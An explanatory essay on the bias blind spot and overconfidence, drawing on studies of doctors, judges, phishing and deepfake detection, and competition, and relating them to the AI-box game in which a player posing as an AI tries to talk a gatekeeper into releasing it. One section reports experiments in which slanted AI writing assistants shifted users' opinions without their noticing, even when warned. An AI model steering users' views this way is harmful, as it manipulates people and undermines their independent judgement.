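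A further study tested whether people judge others by behaviour only because they cannot read their thoughts. Observers read the thoughts that voters had written down while considering three ballot proposals, each shown with the positions of the two main parties. The observers still saw more party influence than the voters saw in themselves (4.84 against 3.97). Voters who had written down thoughts about their party tended to admit to more influence, with a correlation of .58. For observers the correlation was .06, so they practically ignored this evidence. Voters who judge by their own thoughts can detect an influence well enough only when it leaves a trace there.

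People judge whether they are biased partly by how they feel. Pronin's chapter in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, edited by Zanna (2009), describes an experiment in which students at an elite university read a plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern United States. Nearly everyone opposed it, but students from the Northeast also felt annoyed and took this as a sign that they might be biased. The plan was printed on purple paper, and the researchers told some students that the colour had been irritating people. Northeasterners who heard this saw less bias in themselves. They opposed the plan just as strongly, but could now blame the paper for the annoyance that might otherwise have alerted them to their bias.

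People who feel more objective can be more biased. In *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, Pronin cites a study in which people chose between a man and a woman for police chief. Some read that the man was streetwise and the woman well educated, and others read the reverse. People judged whichever quality the man had to be more important, and those who believed they had been most objective showed the most bias.

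### Does the blind spot hold up?

The basic finding replicates well. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00). This time they also claimed to have fewer everyday shortcomings, such as procrastination, but by a much smaller margin (*d* = 0.34). Pronin's explanation predicts a larger gap for bias than for shortcomings, but it doesn't predict any gap for shortcomings, which looks more like ordinary self-flattery.

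The conformity results have been tested less. In an undergraduate thesis, *Do People Really Think They Are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, Plowman (2020) repeated a study in which students said whether social influence had led them to buy an iPod, but asked about iPhones instead. Students thought their classmates' choice of phone had influenced them less than it had influenced the average student. They did not think a close friend had been influenced less than the average student, so the result isn't just a habit of treating any individual as less of a conformist than the crowd. However, the Stanford students in the first blind-spot survey made an exception for one of their parents, whom they rated as no more biased than themselves.

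That detail supports a rival explanation. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, point out that the questionnaires first tell people that a bias is common and then ask whether the average person has it. It is sensible to agree, but the statement gives people no specific information about themselves or their mothers. In two experiments with 1,057 people, Mandel and colleagues found the blind spot for all 18 biases they asked about. As their explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and were mostly in the upper half of the scale. In the first experiment, 74 percent of people rated others above the midpoint, while 50 percent rated themselves above it.

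They found little support for the introspection illusion. People said they relied more on general behaviour than on looking inward, even when judging themselves, and differences in their reported methods accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot. However, this test relies on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people are bad at reporting this. The rival explanation also does not account for Pronin's voting experiments, where people judged actual records of votes. That explanation is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap in questionnaires, but a weaker reason to doubt that people overlook influences on themselves.

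Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. That study relied partly on self-reported test scores. Mandel and colleagues gave participants a reasoning test and found the same small correlation (.20) in both experiments.

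In the second experiment, more able people were less prone to three of the six biases tested, including the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. This might have justified a larger gap between how biased they thought they were and how biased they thought others were, but it did not account for their larger blind spot. The correlation also arose differently in the two experiments, since more able people rated themselves as less biased in the first and rated others as more biased in the second. An earlier study by Scopelliti and colleagues had found no such link. It seems safe to say that ability does not protect people from the blind spot, but it is less certain that ability makes it worse.

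### What it takes to undo an influence

To remove an unwanted influence on a judgement, a person must not only notice it but also want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgement accordingly. Wilson, of the stockings study, and Nancy Brekke set out these requirements in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994).

A hypothetical reviewer would give a grant application 60 points out of 100, but a pleasant lunch with the applicant adds 10 points to her opinion. If she subtracts a correction *c*, her final score is 60 + 10 − *c*, which is right only if *c* is 10.

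| What goes wrong | What the reviewer does | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| She does not notice that the lunch affected her | Nothing | 70 |
| She thinks the lunch gave her a fair impression of the applicant | Nothing | 70 |
| She thinks the effect was small | Subtracts 3 | 67 |
| She thinks the effect was huge | Subtracts 20 | 50 |
| She thinks the lunch made her too strict | Adds 5 | 75 |
| She knows the right correction but can't stop liking the application | Subtracts 10 on the form, then argues for the application | 60 on paper, 70 in her opinion |

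The bias blind spot keeps people from noticing that they have been influenced. A reviewer who knows that lunches sway reviewers in general might suspect that one swayed her, but she still won't know how many points to subtract. She could also correct for an influence that never occurred. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 percent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. The noise had no detectable effect, so students who raised their ratings to compensate would have made them less accurate.

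### People paid to be impartial

One might expect professional training to help with all of these requirements. Doctors, forensic examiners and judges know that others may try to sway them, and they have strong reasons to resist.

In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 trainee doctors about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Unless trainees are very different from other doctors, many must have been wrong about themselves or their colleagues. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2003 article by Dana and Loewenstein that describes the same pattern.

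Prescription records suggest that the doctors were wrong at least partly about themselves. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) compared the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors with the payments they received from drug companies. Almost all the payments were for meals, which cost less than 20 dollars on average. Doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had accepted none, and those who had accepted more meals tended to prescribe it more. Companies may prefer to feed doctors who already like their products, so the comparison doesn't prove that the meals caused the difference. But a doctor can't rule out the meals' influence by examining her own reasoning. She will find medical reasons for each prescription, and they may be good ones, since the promoted drug usually works.

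Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets and other traces, often knowing what the police suspect. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 examiners in 21 countries. About 71 percent agreed that bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, 52 percent that it was one in their own speciality, and 26 percent that it affected their own judgements. Many also believed that they could set their expectations aside by an effort of will. A 2018 survey of 1,099 forensic mental health evaluators by Zapf and colleagues also found that evaluators were more likely to see bias in their field than in themselves, and that many believed they could overcome it by willpower.

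A small experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gives some reason to doubt that people can set aside information they have been told to ignore. Five fingerprint experts were each given a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier. They did not recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that this was a pair the FBI had notoriously matched by mistake. The experts were supposed to ignore this and look only at the prints, but four of the five changed their conclusion. Five people are too few to show how often this happens in real cases, but each expert was contradicting their own earlier judgement, so differences in skill between experts can't explain the result.

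Judges are a better test of the later requirements, because the law tells them what to ignore. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave 265 American judges written cases, some with evidence that a judge may not consider. In one case, judges who knew that the plaintiff had demanded 10 million dollars during settlement talks awarded more than twice as much on average as judges who did not. A confidential conversation between a lawyer and client and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim also affected rulings. The judges knew which information was forbidden and could easily see which side it favoured, but they apparently misjudged how much it had affected them or could not put it out of their minds.

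But the judges sometimes managed to disregard information they were supposed to ignore. What the police find in a search should not affect whether they had sufficient grounds to search, and judges who knew what the police had found ruled much like those who didn't. Judges also ruled much the same whether or not they knew about a confession obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. The researchers later repeated the search result with about 900 judges. Search law has detailed rules on what counts as sufficient grounds, and following them may direct a judge's attention to the right facts, so that the judge doesn't have to estimate an influence and subtract it. Some workplaces keep the information from the decision-maker altogether.

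### Writing with an AI system's suggestions

When a writing assistant suggests the next few words, people could easily mistake its influence for their own thinking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. People with the biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone.

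Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But in a survey afterwards, without the assistant, participants' stated opinions also leaned towards its side, though less than their posts did. Most had not noticed that the assistant was biased and thought its suggestions were balanced. The study had a proper comparison group, so it shows a real average effect, at least for opinions measured straight after writing.

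Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later ran two experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing, with more than 2,500 participants. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

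Wilson and Brekke's requirements offer a likely explanation. A warned user knows that the suggestions may be slanted, but not how far they have moved her. If she examines her thinking to find out, she finds arguments she has just written, some in her own words and some in suggested words she accepted with a keystroke. Like the man with the earrings, she may think these were her reasons all along.

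## How feeling safe changes what people expose themselves to and check

Someone who trusts her own judgement may keep using a writing assistant she knows is slanted. This does her little harm if her trust is justified, but otherwise her confidence has exposed her to an influence that a more anxious person would have avoided. Confidence can also lead people to skip checks, such as phoning a supplier before paying an invoice. Researchers have tested the effect on exposure fairly directly in experiments. The effect on checking is less certain because most researchers measured people's confidence and accuracy, but not whether they checked anything.

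### Reading the other side

Some people generally expect to be able to defend their opinions when others attack them. Albarracín and Mitchell (2004), in *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, call this expectation *defensive confidence*. They measured it by asking people how well twelve statements described them, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody". A high score means that a person believes they can defend their opinions, and they may be right.

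Albarracín and Mitchell suspected that people who believe they can defend their views could end up more likely to change them, because they are willing to read opposing arguments, some of which may be good. A student who doubts that she can defend her views may avoid those arguments, and so never read the one that would change her mind.

To test this, they gave the questionnaire to 193 students at the start of a semester. Later that semester, the students said how much they would like to read a pro-choice and a pro-life text about abortion, and then stated their own views. Each student received both texts, tore out the unwanted one and read the other. Both texts made strong arguments. Afterwards the students gave their views again, on a different scale so they could not repeat their earlier answers from memory.

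| Correlation between | Less confident students | More confident students |
|---|---|---|
| Own view and wish to read the text that shared it | .54 | .30 |
| Own view and text actually read | .50 | .30 |
| View before reading and view after | .70 | .37 |

Students with high defensive confidence still leaned towards the side they agreed with, but less than the others did. Their final views were also much less correlated with their original ones. Squaring the correlations in the last row shows that original views accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in final views among the less confident students and 14 percent among the more confident.

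Confident students' views may have been less stable because these students read more of the other side, but the evidence for this is borderline. Once Albarracín and Mitchell took into account which text each student had read, defensive confidence no longer significantly predicted how far students kept their views. But their test of the full path from confidence through reading to change gave p = .055, just above the usual threshold for significance. A correlation also shows only whether students kept their positions relative to one another, not how far or in which direction they moved. Every student read something, so the confident students' views may have been less stable for some other reason.

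The link between confidence and choice of reading is better supported. In another experiment, 75 students wrote a letter about a time when they had felt that nobody could change their mind, or a time when they had felt that anybody could. The first group's choice of text correlated less with their own views (.36) than the second group's did (.69). Since the researchers decided which memory each student wrote about, the feeling of confidence probably caused the difference. Among the 193 students, the more confident ones were more likely to think that they could rebut the opposing text and would still trust their own view after reading it, which suggests how confidence has this effect.

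Confident students seem to have resisted an opposing text better when they did read one. In a supplementary analysis of the same 193 students, Albarracín and Mitchell compared final views, taking into account what each student had read. The less confident students ended up 1.66 points closer to the opposing text, apparently on the seven-point scale that measured final views. The comparison is weakened by the fact that students chose their own texts, since a doubtful student who picked the opposing one may already have been wavering. Still, the result fits earlier work, cited by Albarracín and Mitchell, in which people who were more certain of an opinion defended it better.

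Both results can be true at once, because the change that opposing arguments produce depends on two things:

average change = chance of reading the argument × change in those who read it

A student who is confident she can resist persuasion can still change her opinion more than a doubtful student if she is more likely to read opposing arguments. Suppose the doubtful student has a 20 percent chance of reading an opposing text, and her opinion would shift by 2 points if she did. Her average change is 0.4 points. The confident student's opinion would shift by only 1 point, but she has a 60 percent chance of reading the text, so her average change is 0.6 points. If a teacher makes both students read it, the confident one changes less.

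Confidence does the most harm when people can choose whether to expose themselves to persuasion. A gatekeeper in the AI-box game has to talk with the other player for two hours whether or not he feels safe. His confidence can hurt him by leading him to play, but once the game has started it may even help. A manager, by contrast, is free to decline a salesman's invitation to dinner, and her confidence may be the reason she goes.

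Changing one's mind after reading a good argument is not a failure. Albarracín and Mitchell suggest that people who doubt they can defend their views may cling to stereotypes or avoid a therapist who might question their view of the world. They also point out that weak arguments often leave readers unmoved or push them the other way, so reading widely carries little risk when the other side argues badly. If the confident students made a mistake, it was expecting the reading to leave their views unchanged.

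Their confidence may also have come from easy victories. Albarracín and Mitchell describe an experiment by Tormala and Petty, who asked people to resist a persuasive message and told some of them that it was strong and others that it was weak. People who thought they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their opinion. The label alone produced this effect, so a person can gain confidence by beating an opponent who only seemed strong.

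### Guarding against the wrong influence

People's theories about which influences are dangerous can also lead them to protect themselves badly. Timothy Wilson, of the stockings study, investigated this in 1998 with Daniel Gilbert and Thalia Wheatley. As Albarracín and Mitchell recount, people feared subliminal messages, which appear too briefly or faintly to notice, but expected to resist messages they could see. They were therefore willing to look at ordinary persuasive messages but not subliminal ones, even though ordinary messages are more effective.

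People who make this choice seem to assume that they can control an influence if they notice it. But by Wilson and Brekke's requirements, noticing an influence is only the first step in undoing it.

Subliminal messages may even be fairly easy to defend against. In a 2013 experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues, described in the British Psychological Society's research digest, a simple warning helped protect people from subliminal advertisements. The warning was obviously connected to the choice people then made, so it might help less in ordinary life. By contrast, warnings did not reduce the influence of the slanted writing assistants in Williams-Ceci's experiments, even though users could read every word the assistants suggested.

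### Being sure about an email and being right

Phishing emails imitate messages from a bank, employer or other trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Nobody can phone the sender of every email, so people must choose which ones to check. Checking only the emails they doubt would be a good policy if they doubted the ones they were likely to misjudge.

In *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, Wang, Li and Rao (2016) asked 600 American adults to judge 16 emails each, from a pool of 50 phishing and genuine business emails. After each email, participants rated their chance of being right from 50 percent, a pure guess, to 100 percent. At the end, they estimated what share of the 16 they had judged correctly.

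Participants were right 67 percent of the time but were, on average, 81 percent confident in each answer. Yet when they looked back over the whole task, they estimated that they had been right 68 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call the 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy overprecision, though, as with the question about absinthe, it is equally overestimation. They explain the difference between the two estimates by proposing that people rate a single answer by the reasons they have for it, but a whole task by how hard it felt.

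People can therefore know that they misjudge about a third of emails without knowing which ones. Participants estimated their scores accurately on average, but about 45 percent overestimated, some by up to 63 percentage points, and others underestimated by up to 75.

Confidence was also a weak guide to who was good at the task. Differences in average confidence explained about 7 percent of the differences in accuracy. Agreement with "I can recognize phishing emails" and a similar statement explained 2.5 percent, and estimates of the final score explained about 2 percent. All three measures together explained only about 8 percent. Confident people were a little more accurate on the whole, but an employer who let them skip a security check would exempt many poor judges.

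Optimists were more confident in judging the emails but no more accurate, and the same was true of people who knew the company an email appeared to come from. Familiarity is a particularly bad guide because a forger can choose which company to imitate. People who spent longer on the emails were also more confident, but their accuracy improved by more than their confidence did.

Even confidence that is well calibrated on average can be of little use if it lacks *resolution*. A person has good resolution if she is right much more often when she feels sure than when she feels doubtful. Suppose Maya is 90 percent sure of her judgments about half her emails and 60 percent sure about the rest, but is right about 75 percent of each half. Her average confidence matches her average accuracy, but how sure she feels about an email doesn't help her decide whether to check it.

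Real users seem to have Maya's problem and to be overconfident as well. When 250 people judged 38 emails, half of them phishing, they were 85 percent confident on average but right only 67 percent of the time. When they felt 90 to 99 percent sure about a phishing email, they were right only 56 percent of the time. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better for genuine emails. The share of participants who recognised a phishing email ranged from 15 to 85 percent depending on the email, but average confidence stayed between roughly 80 and 90 percent for all of them.

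Confidence still has some value. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people judging simulated workplace emails were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, for both phishing and genuine messages. The difference was statistically very clear, but it may still be too small to help someone decide whether to open an attachment.

Some of the more striking figures about phishing are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 53 undergraduates by Hong and others, in which 89 percent were confident they could identify phishing emails and about 92 percent misclassified some. These figures are compatible, because even a good judge will misclassify some emails. A study of small businesses by Hayes and colleagues compared people's confidence in their knowledge of computer threats with their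 actual knowledge and found no overconfidence.

### Knowing the odds for everyone else

Warning people that many fall for phishing will not correct the overconfidence of someone who thinks the warning applies only to others. NYU Tandon's *It’s not me — it’s you* describes a 2020 study in which Emily Balcetis, Quanyan Zhu and colleagues showed undergraduates phishing emails that offered a benefit for complying, such as a chance to win an iPad, and told them that the requests were not legitimate. Half of the students said how likely they were to comply, and the other half said how likely "someone like them" was to do so.

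The screen also gave a *base rate*, the share of students elsewhere who had done what the email asked. In one example, 37.3 percent had clicked a link to sign a pledge about illegal film downloads because they thought they had to sign before registering for classes. Students predicted that they were less likely to comply than someone like them. Eye-tracking helped the researchers see when students read the base rate. Students relied on it less when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting the other person's.

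A simple model shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose a student's general impression is that a person has a 5 percent chance of falling for the email, and she then reads that 37 percent did. If she gives the figure a weight of 0.8 when thinking about others, she predicts 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 5, or about 31 percent. If she starts from the same impression but gives the figure a weight of 0.2 when thinking about herself, she predicts about 11 percent.

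People can reasonably rely less on the base rate when making forecasts about themselves, because they know things about themselves that a statistic leaves out. But that can't justify a whole group's belief that its members are safer than people just like them. In *Stuck on a phishing lure*, the researchers report that forecasts for self and others did not differ when the scenarios posed no risk. This suggests that students were partly protecting a flattering view of themselves.

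The study can't show how wrong the students were, because none of them had a real chance to click. They also knew the emails were fraudulent, which a real victim wouldn't. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that companies often give employees base rates to encourage safer habits and concludes that this may not work. The inference is sensible, but the experiment tested predictions, not how employees behave after seeing base rates.

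### Fake voices and faces

A *deepfake*, a video or recording created or altered with AI, may give people nothing as definite to check as the address or link in an email. The 2026 studies mostly found that people were more confident than accurate, but their results differ on whether more confident people are more often right.

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos from each of two collections. Participants judged every video twice and were told the correct answer each time. After each collection, they rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Their confidence averaged 78 percent for the first collection and 77 for the second, but they had been right only 66 and 64 percent of the time. By each rating, they had been told the correct answer 80 times for that collection, which should have given them a fair idea of how often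 they were wrong. However, some may have used the scale loosely, without meaning that 78 percent confidence was an estimate of how many videos they had judged correctly.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy doesn't depend on that interpretation. More confident people judged the first collection more accurately, with a correlation of .36. For the second collection, the correlation was .09, too small to distinguish from zero. The same 110 people judged both collections, but their confidence didn't reliably identify who would judge the second one well. Everyone saw the collections in the same order, so the change might be due to fatigue or practice rather than the videos themselves.

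Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge two real and two fake videos each. Participants were right about 79 percent of the real videos and 72 percent of the fakes, but their confidence was almost the same for both, at 3.57 and 3.56 out of 5.

Chen and Goh also report a higher "expected calibration error" for fakes (.32) than for real videos (.24). This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers given with similar confidence. With only two videos of each kind per person, the score exaggerates the problem. Someone who is 75 percent sure of a single answer and gets it right has an error of .25, even if she is right 75 percent of the time over many answers. The confidence ratings are better evidence that people did not notice their difficulty.

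In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hearing people judged 88 percent of clips correctly, and deaf and hard-of-hearing people judged 76 percent correctly. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness in both groups, and a worse one among the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, who had more need to know when to ask for help.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), however, only 9 of 24 participants believed they could spot deepfakes in daily life. But the group as a whole correctly identified 73 percent of the fakes. Those who doubted themselves may have been sensible to assume that a fake would be harder to notice when nobody had told them to look for one. Asking people about daily life and asking them about a clip they have just seen can give opposite impressions of how overconfident they are.

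AI voices in scam phone calls are the clearest case in which confidence does not predict accuracy. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) could hardly distinguish AI voices from human ones, but they remained confident, often even when they were wrong. They relied on features of natural speech that the AI voices reproduced. More than half said their confidence fell as the task went on, so they had some sense that something was wrong. But if everyone is guessing, no listener is better than the others, and confidence cannot predict who will be right.

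These results suggest that confidence is informative only when people can detect a difference between real and fake examples. People judging emails can still look for a misspelt address, and their confidence is slightly informative. As forgers remove such signs, accuracy will fall, but confidence may not if people keep trusting the signs they learned to look for in older fakes.

### What people do when they feel sure

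Wang and colleagues and Hashmi and colleagues both expect that being confidently wrong makes people less likely to check, but neither group measured this. Participants in the email study saw pictures of emails and could not click on anything, and those in the video study could not look for other evidence.

In a study of false news, Lyons and colleagues tested how well Americans judged headlines and also had records of the websites those people visited. Overconfident people visited untrustworthy sites more often. Chen and Goh cite other research in which such people were less likely to verify information with outside sources. Both findings fit the idea that feeling safe makes people careless, but people might also become overconfident by spending time on sites where they read that they see through lies that fool everyone else.

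Evidence on fraud relies more heavily on self-reports. *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults*, a 2025 survey of 820 Malaysians, found that overconfident people were more likely to have been victims of online fraud. Self-awareness and trust in banks did not predict victimisation. The survey did not observe anyone dealing with a fraudster, and confident people may meet more fraudsters because they do more business online. Surveys by companies that sell security training deserve even more caution, because they can show how many employees say they feel safe but not how those employees behave, and the companies benefit if the gap between feeling safe and behaving safely looks alarming.

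Company records don't show that overconfident employees consistently avoid training or asking for help. Frank and colleagues combined their security quiz with records of employees' training and requests to the IT help desk. The 1,505 employees who overestimated their scores fell into four groups. One, mostly older men, contacted the help desk less than twice a year on average. Another, mostly young employees, spent unusually little time on security training. But a group of 371, mainly female part-timers, spent more time on training than colleagues who had not overestimated themselves, and a group of 232, mostly senior managers, contacted the help desk nearly ten times a year. These two groups made up about 40 percent of the employees who overestimated themselves. Many of the requests, however, may have been about problems unrelated to security, such as broken laptops, and the part-timers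 may have taken longer mainly because they found the training difficult.

The most direct comparison is between how 98 of the 250 people judged the 38 emails and what had happened on their home computers, where they had agreed to run monitoring software. People with better resolution, meaning their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, were somewhat less likely to have malicious files (a correlation of −.27). Calibration did not reliably predict such files, and neither measure predicted visits to malicious websites. The result is fragile because 84 of the 93 computers with usable data had at least one malicious file, leaving only nine clean ones for comparison. If it holds up, a general feeling of safety matters less than whether people feel uneasy about the particular messages that should worry them.

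## Why people expect to beat a stronger opponent

Predicting the result of a contest requires judging two people, which makes it harder than judging one's own skill at spotting forged emails. A chess player can improve all year and still lose to someone who improved more. People tend to think mostly about their own side, and some treat their failure to imagine losing as a sign that they can't lose. These habits can lead a person to expect to beat someone who is plainly better, though they sometimes produce the opposite mistake. In two AI-box games for which both players published forecasts, it was the persuader who was badly overconfident.

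### Forgetting the competition

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported an experiment in which students chose whether to enter an imaginary market. Before each round, the researchers announced the market's capacity, *c*. The *c* highest-ranking entrants shared 50 dollars, every other entrant lost 10 dollars, and students who stayed out neither won nor lost anything. In some rounds chance determined the ranks. In others they depended on a test of trivia or puzzles that the students would take later. If *n* students entered, and *n* was at least as large as *c*, the entrants together earned

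total profit = 50 − 10 × (*n* − *c*)

When the capacity was four and nine people entered, the five who missed out lost as much in total as the other four won. When eleven entered, the group lost 20 dollars overall.

More students entered when skill determined the ranks than when chance did, so entrants earned less. The difference was largest among students who had signed up knowing that their pay would depend on skill. Most entrants expected the group of entrants to lose money but expected to make a profit themselves. Camerer and Lovallo called this *reference group neglect*. In *Overconfidence*, Collins writes that the students seem to have overlooked that the others had also chosen to take part and thought they were skilled. Some may have entered because they enjoyed being tested on things they knew, but that doesn't explain why they expected to make money.

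People neglect their competitors even when a change obviously affects everyone. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, asked 46 students to imagine a sociology class in which grades depended only on rank and their own scores so far had been average. Some read that the professor had cancelled two review sessions before the final exam. Others read that the professor had dropped the last unit and would use the time for review. Either change would affect the whole class, so neither should have altered the rank an average student expected. But students who read about the added review expected to finish at the 71st percentile on average, and those who read about the cancelled sessions expected the 61st. Students who read about neither change expected the 68th, well above the middle of the class, where the story had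 placed them.

In a second experiment, 89 students judged how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class. Seventy said that an exam written for graduate students would hurt their chances, 17 said it would make no difference, and two said it would help. Exactly half of a class finishes in the top half however hard the exam is, so the exam can't have hurt nearly everyone's chances. Some of the 70 may still have been right, because a hard exam can hurt certain students more than others.

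The error is easiest to see with only two players. In another contest from the same series of experiments, which Moore and Healy describe, students estimated their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Their average estimate was 6 percent, but it should have been 50 percent, because one of the two players has to win, leaving ties aside. Each student apparently thought about how little she knew about the plants and forgot that her opponent knew just as little.

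Neglecting the competition can make people overconfident when something helps everyone and less confident when something hurts everyone. Kruger et al. (2008) give the example of wildcards in poker, which make players more confident of winning even though they help everyone at the table. In Don Moore's research on negotiation, both the buyer and the seller thought a shared deadline would hurt them and help the other side. Collins describes another experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which people deciding whether to start a business gave too much weight to their own qualities and too little to their competitors'. Too many entered industries that looked easy, and too few entered those that looked hard.

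Windschitl and colleagues identify two reasons for this neglect. One is *egocentrism*, which here means that people think more readily about themselves than about their opponents because they know more about themselves. The other is *focalism*, the tendency to consider mainly the evidence about whichever outcome a question mentions. A gatekeeper asked "How likely are you to hold out?" tends to think about his own willpower, while one asked "How likely is the other player to get out?" tends to think about the other player's skill. If a gatekeeper answers the two questions separately, his estimates may not add up to 100 percent, as they should.

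Kruger et al. argue that giving more weight to oneself is partly rational, because people have better evidence about themselves. In a study by Moore and Small (2007), people made smaller errors in comparing themselves with others when they received accurate information about the others. Someone who knows nothing about her opponent can only assume he is ordinary. But a gatekeeper who knows that his opponent has already persuaded someone else to open the box has some evidence about that opponent, and he is mistaken to consider only his own firmness.

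### Easy tasks and overplacement

People can overplace themselves even if they make good use of everything they know. Moore and Healy show this by dividing a person's quiz score into two parts:

Xᵢ = S + Lᵢ

*S* is the average score on the quiz, which depends on how easy it is, and Lᵢ is how far person *i* does better or worse than average through skill or luck. Suppose a woman expects an average score of 5 out of 10 and has no reason to think she is better than other people. She takes the quiz and learns that she scored 8. Her three extra points could mean that the quiz was easy, that she did unusually well, or some of both. She should divide them according to how uncertain she was about each explanation:

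E[S | xᵢ] = *m* + [v_S ÷ (v_S + v_L)] × (xᵢ − *m*)

Here *m* is the average she expected. The variances v_S and v_L measure how uncertain she was about the quiz and about her own standing. If they are equal, she attributes half of the surprise to the quiz:

E[S | xᵢ] = 5 + ½ × (8 − 5) = 6.5

She therefore expects other people to score 6.5 and thinks she is 1.5 points ahead of them. If the quiz was easy and everybody scored 8, she overplaces herself by 1.5 points. If she had scored 2 on a quiz that was hard for everyone, she would have expected others to score 3.5 and placed herself 1.5 points too low. Neither mistake requires vanity. With her score of 8, she can also underestimate her lead. If the average was 5, she is 3 points ahead but thinks she is only 1.5 points ahead.

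Moore and Healy's 82 students behaved much as the model predicts. Before each quiz, they expected an average score of 5.36, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and overrated themselves relative to others by about half a point. On the hard quizzes they averaged 0.71 and underrated themselves relative to others by 1.36 points. These errors did not shrink over 18 quizzes, although the students saw both scores after each one, because they did not know how hard the next quiz would be. Students who were less certain about other people's scores made larger errors, which also fits the model.

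Saying "no" for two hours sounds easy. In 2013 a gatekeeper called Alexei, who was looking for an opponent, wrote that he didn't understand how people kept letting the AI out: "It's not that hard to say no!" To someone who thinks anyone should be able to refuse, the gatekeepers who gave in must seem unusually weak. Alexei considered this explanation before his game, writing that he was either underestimating how convincing people could be or overestimating other people's defences.

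But the quiz-takers judged how well they had done after finishing the quiz, whereas a gatekeeper judges a conversation he has only imagined. In Sommers and Bohns's experiments, the people who imagined a stranger asking for their unlocked phone also thought it would be easier to refuse than it was. A less reliable impression should carry less weight. Suppose the woman has only a rough feeling that she scored 8, and the error in that feeling has the same variance as each of her other two uncertainties. Her best estimate of her own score is then 7, and her best estimate of other people's is 6. Someone who feels confident about a task she has never attempted should move her estimate even closer to what she would expect of an ordinary person.

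The model also covers comparisons between people who face the same task, such as two gatekeepers. The AI player's task is the reverse of the gatekeeper's, so if refusing is easy, persuading is hard, and the gatekeeper's confidence is justified. There is a good argument that refusing is easy. A program that answered "no" to every message would never lose, and nothing stops a gatekeeper from doing the same. A weak chess player has no such method against a strong one. It remains uncertain whether the gatekeeper will still want to keep saying no after two hours of conversation, and he can't infer that from how simple the plan is.

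### Being unable to imagine a defeat

The gatekeeper who lost to Yudkowsky in July 2002 had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI might say to get out. Cryptographers warn against a similar mistake with *Schneier's law*, named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, which holds that anyone can design a code that they themselves can't break. The designer's failure to break it shows only that the code is too hard for the designer. Cryptographers trust a code after many skilled people have tried to break it and failed.

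A failed search for a winning argument is still some evidence that none exists, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the gatekeeper's initial estimate of the chance that his opponent has a winning argument. Let *q* be the chance that the gatekeeper would think of such an argument himself if there were one. If he thinks for a while and finds nothing, his new estimate should be

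*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some argument would persuade him, then looks for one and finds none. If he would find such an argument nine times out of ten when one exists, his estimate should fall to about 9 percent. If he would find it only one time in five, his estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. His failure to imagine losing is therefore fairly good evidence that he would beat an unimaginative opponent, but very weak evidence that he would beat one who can think of things he can't.

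People may also search less thoroughly than they think for ways they could lose. Alexei recalls thinking much more seriously about how the AI might win once he had put money on the game. He then found conditions under which he might feel compelled to let it out, and he asked for a rule change. Earlier, he had been unable to imagine losing partly because he had not tried very hard.

In essays on intelligence, Yudkowsky uses chess to explain how people can sensibly forecast a game against a stronger player. An amateur can predict with great confidence that she will lose to a grandmaster, even though she can't predict the grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as the grandmaster. The amateur should base her forecast on the two players' past results rather than on the moves she can imagine.

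Chess has a formula for doing this. Players have *Elo ratings*, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. The expected score of player A against player B is

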